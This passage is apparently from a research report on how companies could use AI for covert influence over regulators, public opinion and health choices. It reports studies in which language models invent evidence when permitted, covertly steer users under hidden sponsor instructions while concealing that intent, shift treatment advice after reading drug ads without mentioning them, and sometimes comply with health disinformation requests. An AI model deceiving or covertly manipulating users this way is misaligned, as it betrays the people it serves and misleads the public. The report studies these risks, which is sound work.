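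Suppose a nicotine manufacturer emails 500,000 customers and 2 per cent of them, or 10,000 people, open a chat. If the petition results carried over, the chat would add between 1,280 and 1,970 signatures. Switching from the worst strategy to the best would add 750 more, and getting 4 per cent of customers to open the chat would double the total. Even 1,280 is more than the number of responses most EU consultations receive, though customers who open the email might have signed anyway, in which case the chatbot would add fewer signatures.

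### Doubt and misleading facts

Manufacturing doubt is harder than recruiting supporters, because it requires people to believe something the evidence contradicts. The nearest test is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026), in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and a chatbot argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The difference between the two effects was small enough to be chance. The ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards, was about as persuasive in both directions.

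This changed when the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the theory by just 4.6 points when arguing for it, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against it. In some conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Where it kept promoting the theory, it used true facts selectively or without their context. Corporate spin has long worked the same way, and software that checks claims one at a time would miss it.

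The choice of model also matters. In the last of the four experiments, the researchers gave four leading models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A company whose model did this could try another one.

Other results are more reassuring. When a second chatbot corrected the false claims straight afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also reluctant to spread a theory, and conversations promoting it did little to make them more willing to post in its favour, so a company might not be able to rely on customers to pass its doubts on to friends.

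These participants started near the middle of the scale, but most people already accept that smoking causes cancer. Costello and colleagues leave to future work whether a chatbot can create doubt in people who are fairly sure of a belief.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers ensured that the persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when the subject has to come up by itself. The researchers built a general chatbot with web search and voice features, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 people enrolled, although the study paid them. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot through tasks such as planning trips and checking facts.

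The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into two groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. The others used the chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

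The hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers also treated answers to one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as votes. The open conversation shifted 21 votes in a hundred, while the hidden instruction shifted 1, too few to tell apart from chance.

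Velez and colleagues chose basic income, which should have been an easy subject because few Americans hold firm views on it and it fits into everyday talk about work and money. But after five weeks, only a third of the group whose chatbot had the hidden instruction had come across it. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the group had come across the subject at least once. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of their conversations.

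The 40 per cent of people who did not hear the hidden argument account for only part of the gap. The researchers estimate that those who did hear it moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth as far as people in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more often but did not move further. One likely reason is that the hidden mentions were short, totalling about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

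The models were skilled enough to persuade people. In a separate test, where the researchers set basic income as the topic, the same two models shifted people's views by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The limiting factor was getting people to sit through a full argument. Passing mentions are easier to arrange but have much less effect.

Participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they had used it just as much during the study. A company could push harder than these researchers did, or train the model to persuade, but more users would probably notice. The study may overstate the effect hidden persuasion could have in ordinary life, because participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week.

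A health company might find this easier if its sponsored chatbot answered health questions, because someone who asks how to stop smoking has already raised the subject the company wants to discuss. An experiment on product choice, covered in the next section, is closer to that situation.

### What a company would have to buy

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many people a company would have to reach to shift a whole country's opinion. Suppose it wants to raise average agreement with its position by one point in a country of 10 million adults. If each conversation moves a person 12.9 points, about 775,000 people would have to talk to its chatbot for 15 minutes. For the one-point rise to remain several months later, when the effect of each conversation has fallen to 1.9 points, about 5.3 million people would have to do so, more than half of all adults. The estimate assumes that the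 public would respond as paid volunteers did, which probably overstates the effect.

The main cost would be finding those people, and companies can already buy access to them through advertising. Velez and colleagues compare the effect of their hidden instruction to that of campaign advertisements. Both effects are small, but an advertiser can buy millions of showings and needs only a few seconds of each viewer's time. If a company may advertise freely, AI adds little to its power over mass opinion. A chatbot may be more tempting where the law bans a company's advertising, as Dutch law does for tobacco, because it can reach people whom advertisements cannot.

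A company that wants a regulator to see opposition has a much easier task. It needs a few thousand people who already agree with it, and it may have their email addresses. The gains in the petition experiments were largest among people like these, and the effect only has to last until each person sends a comment. The chatbot does not have to be especially persuasive, because every strategy in the second petition experiment worked.

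A threat modeller should begin with how the company would reach people, such as through its shops, a loyalty scheme, an app or a patient group's mailing list. Two companies with the same language model could differ a hundredfold in how many people they can reach with it. The modeller should also give separate estimates for a campaign to recruit commenters and one to change public opinion, and rate the first as more likely to succeed.

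This emphasis on exposure is open to objections. Participants in the first Hackenburg experiment could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average, so people may enjoy arguing with a chatbot more than the field experiment suggests. People are also using chatbots for more and more of their daily lives. And small shifts in opinion sometimes matter, for example in a close local vote on a sugary drinks tax.

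### Health questions that remain open

Most of this evidence concerns political opinions and may not carry over to health. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. It reports nine Google DeepMind experiments on public policy, health and finance, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards, then made decisions, some involving money. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by topic and country. A figure from British politics is therefore a weak basis for predicting what Indian consumers would do about a food supplement. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict whether it succeeded, so counting those techniques in a company's chat logs would be a poor measure of harm.

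Among health behaviours, vaccination has the best evidence on AI persuasion. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents* reports a trial in China in which parents of students in half of 180 school classes got access to a chatbot about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer.

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, 7.1 per cent of parents in the classes given the chatbot had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment over two weeks, against 1.8 per cent of parents in the classes that received only usual care. The trial provided the exposure to the chatbot, which a company would have to pay for. Some of the gain may also come from the extra attention these parents received rather than from the chatbot's arguments.

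Chatbots' advantage shrinks when researchers compare them with good ordinary materials. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), two kinds of chatbot did no better than public health materials at getting parents interested in further information about vaccines. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* describes a trial of HPV messages in which a chatbot briefly raised parents' intentions to vaccinate but had no lasting advantage over public health materials.

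All these vaccine chatbots encouraged something doctors recommend. A company might want the opposite, such as a smoker who puts off quitting or a parent who stops worrying about sweetened drinks. Addiction could make the smoker easier to persuade, because the chatbot would be offering a reason to do what the smoker already wants, but none of these experiments tested that. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues name vaccination and dieting as higher-stakes behaviour that still needs testing. They used fluoride and artificial sweeteners as neutral topics for their control group, although companies and health officials have argued about both for years.

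It is also unclear how much people would discount a chatbot if they knew that a manufacturer was behind it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a related warning on 2,144 Americans. Before ChatGPT tried to correct a mistaken economic belief, some participants read that it was biased against their political party. The strongest warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and people who read it argued back more. Since most of the effect remained, a chatbot with a disclosed sponsor might still persuade many people. But people may distrust a cigarette company more than they distrust a chatbot they think is politically biased.

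The last gap is that these experiments tested members of the public, not the officials who read the comments. A civil servant who has read thousands of letters about flavoured nicotine may react very differently to one more.

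## Estimating what AI adds to manufactured science and to chatbot advice

Companies paid for ghostwritten reviews long before AI because a source that seems independent is more convincing. An official who no longer trusts letters about flavoured nicotine may still trust a review in a medical journal, and a smoker who ignores advertisements may still trust a chatbot's answer. AI makes manufactured science cheaper, mainly by cutting the cost of writing and data analysis, but large companies could already afford both. Influencing chatbot advice is a new method for companies.

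The recent evidence on AI and science concerns academics padding their CVs, businesses that sell papers to academics, and a group of climate contrarians, rather than companies protecting a product. It shows what a company could do with these tools, but it does not show that any company has used them this way.

### Reviews and the people who sign them

A literature review summarises earlier studies, so it needs no laboratory or patients. DesignWrite charged Wyeth $20,000 for each review of its hormone drugs, and a current language model can draft one in minutes for almost nothing. Using a model for the 20 reviews Wyeth assigned would have saved about $400,000, which is not much for a large drug company.

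The secrecy AI provides is probably worth more to the company than the money it saves. Fugh-Berman could reconstruct Wyeth's ghostwriting because the contractor's emails and invoices survived. An employee who drafts reviews with a language model on the company's own computers needs no contractor, though someone still has to send the draft to the professor who will sign it.

AI cannot replace the professor as a paper's named author. According to Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?*, many journals forbid listing an AI tool as a co-author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, explains that software cannot take responsibility for a paper or declare a conflict of interest.

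A group of climate contrarians ignored this convention in March 2025, when it published a paper that denied human responsibility for climate change and credited Grok 3, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI, as first author. Grok generated most of the text and the human authors edited it. The journal, *Science of Climate Change*, accepted the paper 12 days after submission. The journal's publisher opposes mainstream climate science, and Science Feedback could not find the journal in several databases of scientific literature. One of the human authors, Willie Soon, has received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry, according to The Pen PK's *Experts Warn ‘AI-Written’ Paper Is Latest Spin on Climate Change Denial*, though that does not show that the industry paid for this paper.

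A blog post that shared the paper still drew more than a million views, and some academics worried that an AI author would make the argument look objective. So a company that wants to reach the public might not need a respectable journal. A paper like this would do little to influence a regulator, though, because the regulator's scientists would look up the journal.

### Reanalysing public data

One of the most popular free health datasets is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which examines and interviews about 10,000 Americans in each two-year round. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that linked a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition, such as depression. They found an average of four a year from 2014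 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

The researchers suspect paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for paying clients, and think AI helped the mills. The timing mostly fits, but the rise began in 2022, and ChatGPT didn't come out until that November. Ready-made software for extracting NHANES data probably helped as well.

The latest survey has more than 700 variables, so a program can test thousands of pairs. At the usual statistical threshold, about one in 20 tests of unrelated variables will appear significant by chance. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for the number of tests in 28 papers that each linked some factor to depression, 15 of the findings were no longer statistically significant.

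A company defending a product usually wants a study that finds no link, and a researcher can get that result by using less data. Suppose 20 years of survey data show a link between a sweetener and a disease, and the estimate is three times its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance. Researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. With only four years of data, the standard error would be about 2.2 times as large, so the same estimate would be only about 1.3 times its standard error. The paper could then truthfully report no significant association.

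The papers that Suchak and colleagues reviewed used a median of four years of data, although many of the survey's measures go back to 1999. Of 14 papers on one marker of inflammation, only four used all the available years. Suchak and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had chosen the years to get a particular result. Statisticians could always cheat in this way, but AI lets one person try every combination of years, ages and sexes in an afternoon and write up the most useful result.

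Datasets other than NHANES also have this problem. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) compared publication counts for 36 health datasets with a forecast from earlier years. Nine datasets showed signs of exploitation. Papers using those nine totaled 23,005 in 2025, three times as many as in 2022, and about half were in excess of the forecast. Papers on genomics, the comparison field, grew 1.4-fold over the same period.

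One of the nine is the US Food and Drug Administration's collection of reports about suspected side effects, and the number of papers using it rose 5.6-fold. A drug maker could use such reports to make a rival's product look dangerous, even though counting them doesn't show that the drug caused the harm. Spick and colleagues blame paper mills and do not name any company.

The large number of weak papers has also made editors more careful. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers, two large publishers, announced that they would no longer consider studies based solely on NHANES without additional research. This policy makes acceptance harder for honest researchers too. But the 341 papers that Suchak and colleagues found had appeared in 147 journals, mostly of moderate standing, and a paper in one of those journals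 may be enough for a company that only wants something to cite in a consultation response.

AI can reanalyse an existing survey, but it cannot recruit 2,000 teenagers and follow them for five years to see who starts smoking. A company that needs new data still has to pay for the study, unless it is willing to fabricate the results.

### Letters and expert comments

Journals often publish letters commenting on recent studies without outside review. The malaria researcher Carlos Chaccour became suspicious of a letter about his team's study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The letter wrongly accused the team of overlooking research on mosquito resistance that the team itself had done, according to *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* (Pandey, 2026). The letter's author had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025.

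In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues then analysed more than 730,000 letters published between 2005 and September 2025. They found a small group of authors who had published very few letters before 2023 but ranked in the top 5 per cent afterwards. The group's letters appeared in 1,930 journals. The *Lancet* printed 175 of them and the *New England Journal of Medicine* 122, according to *Pandora’s Box*, a medical journal column. So letters can get into journals where a formulaic paper would be very hard to publish.

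The letter writers seem to want longer publication lists. Pandey, a cancer surgeon, points out that each letter counts towards the totals that help academics win promotion and funding. He says the letters typically include complaints about wide confidence intervals and model fit that would apply to almost any study. *Neurosurgical Review* retracted 129 letters and commentaries that it suspected people had mass-produced with AI, and it stopped accepting letters for a time.

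A company might want a criticism of every unfavourable study of its product within days of publication, but it has no use for 80 letters on unrelated topics. *An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing*, an editorial by a group of journal editors (Morley, Kost and colleagues, 2025), describes how people can now search the literature for new papers, have AI critique each one, and turn the critique into a letter. APCO's staff did similar monitoring for Philip Morris by hand. A company's scientists know the research on their product well, so they could steer the model away from the generic complaints that gave the other letters away. Pandey thinks clinical readers and trainees often accept such critiques at face value.

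The letters still need signatures, and a doctor who signed a complaint about every vaping study would soon attract attention. Using many doctors would avoid this, but each would have to know about the arrangement.

Expert comment has the same bottleneck. Opinion articles, quotes for journalists and testimony to committees were already easy to write without AI. In 1993 APCO apparently had opinion articles ready and was looking for people to sign them. AI makes it easier to invent an expert, and Pandey mentions a suspicious letter writer, possibly a fabricated persona, who contacted several editors at once. An invented expert might get a letter published by a busy editor but could not give evidence to a parliamentary committee.

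### Advertising inside chatbots

A company can influence chatbot advice by paying to appear in someone else's assistant, running its own assistant, or publishing material that assistants later repeat.

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers have used ChatGPT Ads, that the ads now run in 89 countries, and that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

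The rules exclude many of the companies that worry public health researchers most. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on 20 November, ban ads for cigarettes, vapes, nicotine products, alcohol, and supplements with unsupported health claims, as well as ads that argue for or against a public policy. Advertisers of health products need OpenAI's approval and generally have to be in the United States. The approved categories include hospitals, health insurance, medical tests, consumer devices, some supplements, and "disease awareness campaigns without policy advocacy". OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user or someone close to them.

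The awareness category deserves the most attention. Opioid makers once ran unbranded campaigns that encouraged young people to ask for pain medicine, and a campaign about an under-treated condition can similarly encourage people to ask for a drug without naming it. OpenAI requires advertisers to state truthfully who they are, but a user who sees a patient foundation's name may not know who funds it.

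These rules change often. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* lists four changes between March and August. In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations that involve medical advice. SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, found ads on 28.69 per cent of the healthcare questions it tried in July, but it chose questions with a commercial purpose, so the figure doesn't apply to health conversations in general. WebMD Ignite, an intermediary, now sells ChatGPT advertising services to eligible US health systems, according to Pennic's *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (2026).

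An ad that names its sponsor and appears separately from a chatbot's answer is ordinary advertising. The worry is that the ad might change the answer. OpenAI selects ads with a system separate from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

Researchers led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested what could happen without that separation. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 physician-written clinical cases, sometimes with a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6 per cent of responses with the ad and 35 per cent without it. They mentioned the ad in only 29.9 per cent of free-text answers.

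The ads mostly shifted the models' choices among reasonable treatments, and did not clearly push them towards unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. A doctor who checked the answer against the guidelines would therefore see nothing wrong. This shift may do little harm to an individual patient, but it could be worth a lot to the company whose drug was recommended more often.

The effect also depended on the developer. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an article on a French medical site, reports a shift of more than 20 points for Google's models and between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's, with no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models. The test used the versions available in February 2026, with one ad and one question per conversation. It shows that text some models happen to read can shift their answers in a sponsor's favor, even when nobody has told them to promote anything.

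### A company's own assistant

A company that runs its own assistant can instruct it to favour certain products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how well this works in two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so an uninfluenced participant would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

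| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

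To calculate the detection score, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The score is the average share of the books a person named that were correct, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

The chat format made little difference by itself. A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first sold about as many of them as the search engine did, and sales rose when the chatbot was told to persuade. Adding a label and a warning lowered the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Hiding the intent to persuade lowered it by about 20 points, but the chatbot still sold almost twice as many sponsored books as the search engine, and fewer than 15 per cent of people reported any bias.

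The chatbots persuaded users partly by making the alternatives less appealing. They added caveats to the unsponsored books or gave them short, flat descriptions, and users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did this more. The chatbots seldom made false claims. A nicotine company's assistant could likewise list every side effect of nicotine patches and describe the company's pouches warmly without saying anything false. This tactic would fail the sponsor test if the user did not know who was behind the assistant, and arguably the truth test as well, because the overall impression would mislead.

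This is the most direct evidence on covert steering, but choosing a book is a small decision. Participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead, and more than 60 per cent of every group took the dollar. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books as often as the others, which they take as a sign of real conviction. The large share who took the dollar also suggests that most people did not care much which book they got. Someone choosing a way to stop smoking might care more, and might ask a pharmacist. But the effect on health choices could also be larger, because few patients can judge a medicine from its description the way most readers can judge a novel.

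The comparison has other limits. Each person shopped only once, and the researchers ran the labelled and hidden versions two weeks after the rest, with new participants. The shoppers had also asked for a recommendation, so these chatbots, unlike the one in the eight-week political study, did not have to wait for a chance to make one.

Tobacco companies' customers may soon have an assistant of this kind. STOP's *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online* describes Tobacco Titan, a language model that a Canadian firm called GenAI is reportedly developing for the tobacco industry and its customers. It is supposed to offer information on products and regulations, "health and safety insights", and recommendations for flavours and brands. Its name suggests a connection to tobacco, but users would find it harder to tell that a nicotine company was behind a quit-smoking app with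 a neutral name.

A company could also instruct an assistant to give false health answers, but whether the assistant complies depends on the product. Modi (2026) tested six consumer assistants and found that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of request for health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were substantially vulnerable. A company could switch models if one refused, but the book experiment suggests that it seldom needs to lie to steer a customer.

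### Material that assistants repeat

Assistants learn from published text, and many also search the web, so a company can influence them by publishing. Part of the drug industry already does this openly. *Health AI Assistants*, a guide from the consultancy Artefact, tells drug companies to ask chatbots the questions that patients and doctors ask most, then check whether the answers name their brand and whether they cite their trial or a competitor's. *The invisible influencer* (Everson, 2026), from a medical communications agency, encourages companies to ask how visible their evidence is in answers to doctors' scientific questions.

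None of this is an influence operation if the company publishes accurate material under its own name. But the stakes are considerable, because four in ten consumers who look things up with AI use it to research medicines, according to EMARKETER's *AI citations reward pharma brands with stronger consumer visibility, name recognition*.

STOP, a global network of academic and public health organisations that monitors the tobacco industry, warned on 25 June 2026 that chatbots may repeat the industry's material without revealing its source, according to Génération Sans Tabac's *STOP warns of the tobacco industry's use of artificial intelligence* (2026). STOP argues that decades of industry-funded research, company statements and paid articles are already online, often without a clear link to the industry. It also suspects that the industry may be increasing its presence on Reddit, a discussion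 site that AI models draw on heavily.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. STOP gives no example of a chatbot answer that anyone has traced to tobacco company material. It cites an increase in Reddit posts about nicotine pouches between 2019 and 2021, more than half of them positive. Those posts predate ChatGPT, so they were almost certainly not written to influence it. STOP concedes that a link to the industry is difficult to prove, and some of the posts may simply come from people who like pouches.

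A second study supports part of STOP's argument. Researchers tested 20 language models with false medical claims in more than 3.4 million prompts. The models accepted the claims about 9 per cent of the time when the wording was casual and about 46 per cent when it was clinical, according to Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically*. The claims appeared in the prompts, not in web search results, so the findings may not apply exactly to chatbots that search the web. If formal medical prose makes a model more likely to accept false claims, a ghostwritten review is better suited to influencing chatbots than a hundred Reddit posts.

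Manufactured science and chatbot advice could also reinforce each other in this way. Spick and colleagues worry about mass-produced papers partly because AI tools learn from the scientific literature. A weak paper that no doctor would read might still turn up in an assistant's answer. A retraction may not fix this, because a model that learned from the glyphosate review before its retraction could keep repeating the conclusion unless it checks the journal.

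### Uplift by task

The ratings below are judgments of what AI adds for a large company that already has money, staff and contractors. A small supplement seller would gain more from AI on most of these tasks, because it could not afford the old methods. For comparison, the ratings include two tasks from the earlier evidence on comments and persuasion.

| Task | Uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a literature review | Small | Writing firms already did this for about $20,000; AI mainly improves secrecy |
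| Reanalyse public data | Large | One person can try many years and subgroups quickly, though some publishers now refuse papers based only on NHANES |
| Collect original data | Small | Studies still need participants, time and money |
| Write letters to journals | Large | One person can answer far more studies, but every letter needs a signature |
| Find a credible expert | Small | Journals and committees want a real person who can answer for the work |
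| Get a paper into a respected journal | Small | Editors have become warier of formulaic work |
| Advertise inside ChatGPT | Small | OpenAI bars tobacco, alcohol and policy advocacy, and companies can already advertise elsewhere |
| Steer purchases through the company's own assistant | Large | Hidden steering nearly doubled sponsored choices, though only for e-books |
| Steer health decisions, such as whether to quit smoking | Unknown | The stakes are higher than for a book, and the effect could be larger or smaller |
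| Shape what other firms' assistants say | Unknown | Drug companies are trying openly, but STOP has no traced case of hidden influence |
| Write public comments that look individual | Large | Philip Morris's tool turned menu choices into separate letters |
| Change a whole country's opinion | Small | Reaching people is the main cost, and companies can already buy advertising |

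## Judging whether a company would take the risk

A company that could run a covert campaign with AI may decide not to, because someone might expose it and because it can make the same case lawfully. Economists usually describe this kind of choice as weighing the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. For an influence operation, that comparison has five inputs, and the public evidence on some of them is poor.

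### The comparison

The gain is the value of the outcome the company wants, multiplied by how much the campaign raises the chance of getting it. On the other side are the cost of the campaign, and the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. The campaign pays if

p × V > C + q × L

where p is the added chance of success, V the value of success, C the cost, q the chance of exposure and L the loss if exposure happens.

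In this example with invented numbers, a ministry plans to ban flavoured nicotine pouches, and a year's delay is worth $20 million to a manufacturer. A campaign that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of delay is worth $2 million on average. It costs $1 million, which leaves an average gain of $1 million before counting the risk of exposure. If there is a 20 per cent chance that someone exposes the campaign, the company would still profit on average unless exposure would cost it $5 million or more.

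The table changes one input at a time and gives the loss from exposure above which the campaign no longer pays.

| Input | Starting value | Loss that deters if the input halves | Loss that deters if the input doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added to the chance of delay | 10 | Any loss | $15 million |
| Value of a year's delay | $20 million | Any loss | $15 million |
| Cost of the campaign | $1 million | $7.5 million | Any loss |
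| Chance of exposure | 20% | $10 million | $2.5 million |

Doubling the effect or the value raises the threshold more than halving the cost or the risk does. The value also varies most in practice, since a year's delay could be worth $200,000 to one firm and $200 million to another, while a chance cannot exceed 100 per cent. At $200 million, with all else equal, only a loss above $95 million would deter the firm, and the cost of the campaign would hardly matter.

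The formula shows only whether a campaign would be profitable. Some managers refuse profitable campaigns because deceiving a ministry is wrong, and others approve a contractor's proposal without calculating the profit.

### Whether comments change rules

The 10-point figure is the least certain number in the example. Most of the research is on the United States, where agencies publish both the draft and the final rule, so researchers can compare them.

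In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used language models to split proposed Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules into 12,243 separate requirements, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, and to match public comments to them. The EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the rest. Using that 17.5-point gap as p would be a mistake. Among requirements in the same rulemaking, the association was weaker and could be due to chance, so the rules that attract comments may be the ones that change a lot anyway. Requirements with opponents were no more likely to change than requirements with supporters, and most of the revised requirements had attracted no comment.

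The evidence on organised campaigns is not much more encouraging for a company. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns in US rulemaking, finds little sign that they directly help the coalitions behind them. It describes earlier work by Balla and colleagues on 1,049 campaigns, which found that the EPA cited detailed comments more often than form letters and that its changes more closely matched what the detailed comments requested. But coalitions did better when they brought in more members of Congress, who tended to side with business.

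None of this measures delay, which is what the manufacturer in the example wants. *Policy Influence* mentions one study of whether more comments slow a rule down, but the study covered only nine rules and could not establish a pattern.

Substantive comments seem to have more influence. *When Will They Listen?* found that, on rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. They agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer wording, but to significantly fewer of the requests to change the policy itself. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued data and technical recommendations. Agencies often cite comments to reject them on the record. In Love's study of 854 rules, cited in the same paper, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments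 came with no change to the rule.

So a campaign that only adds volume probably has a p well below 10 points in the United States. If p is 2 points, the manufacturer's expected gain is $400,000, less than half of what the campaign costs. If AI cut that cost to $100,000, the same campaign would be profitable as long as exposure cost the company less than $1.5 million. AI could also fill the letters with invented first-hand evidence, but nobody has measured whether that influences officials.

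Volume might matter more in some cases. The broadband companies behind the 2017 net neutrality campaign wanted to support the regulator's position, not change it. Their internal documents, as The Republic's *NY AG* reports, describe giving the Federal Communications Commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he had already proposed. A campaign like this makes a decision the regulator already favors easier to defend. A local board that decides by majority vote may also be more sensitive to angry emails than a federal agency that has to justify its rule in court. The American findings may not carry over to the European Commission, which works under different law.

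### What exposure has cost

The net neutrality case is the best source on penalties for fake comments, because several firms paid them. Three of the lead generators settled with New York in 2021. Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, React2Media $550,000 and Opt-Intelligence $150,000, according to Inside Towers' *NY AG Fines Companies That Spammed FCC With Fake Comments*. Three more settled in 2023 for sums that add up to $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The six settlements total about $5 million, more than the $4.2 million that the broadband companies spent on the campaign.

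The firms that forged the comments paid these penalties four to six years later. The only harm to the broadband companies was some bad publicity. Philip Morris International also paid no fine when the Dutch advertising committee ruled against its AI comment campaign.

Settlements over harmful products are far larger. In the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, cigarette makers agreed to pay American states about $206 billion over 25 years, but that came 44 years after the industry's "Frank Statement". In 2022, ten years after the Senate began asking about opioid makers' payments to pain groups, Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors finalized an opioid settlement worth up to $26 billion, paid over as long as 18 years.

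These sums are a poor estimate of L because the states sued over the costs of smoking and addiction, and neither settlement assigns a separate amount to a front group or a ghostwritten article. Even the 2006 racketeering judgment did not make the cigarette companies give up their past profits. A covert campaign adds to a company's liability mainly by giving plaintiffs better evidence for a lawsuit about the product.

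Delay reduces these losses further. Shapira and Zingales (2026) made the same comparison in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, using internal papers from DuPont, which used the toxic chemical PFOA to make Teflon. By 1984 its executives knew that PFOA had reached nearby drinking water. Controlling the emissions would have cost about $19 million in 1984 money, but they chose not to. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, most of it in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8 per cent a year, the return on a safe investment in 1984, that was worth only about $100 million when the executives made the decision. For executives who cared only about shareholders' money, controlling the pollution made sense only if they thought the chance of getting caught was above 19 per cent.

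Shapira and Zingales doubt that anyone at DuPont put the probability that high. The company lost because a lawyer who normally defended chemical firms took the case, a West Virginia court had just accepted a new kind of claim, unguarded emails survived, and the plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of 65,000 people. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6 per cent.

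That argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any chain of events seems unlikely once someone lists every link, and DuPont might have lost by some other route. The paper's other evidence is better, and clearly shows that companies had been getting away with not reporting risks. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks they had kept to themselves, and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

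For the pouch manufacturer, a $5 million loss ten years from now is worth about $2.3 million today at a discount rate of 8 per cent. A loss that far off would have to be about $10.8 million to deter the company. Discounting matters less for comment campaigns, which leave public texts that journalists can examine within months, than for ghostwriting. Monsanto's part in the 2000 glyphosate review took 17 years to come out.

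### Reputation

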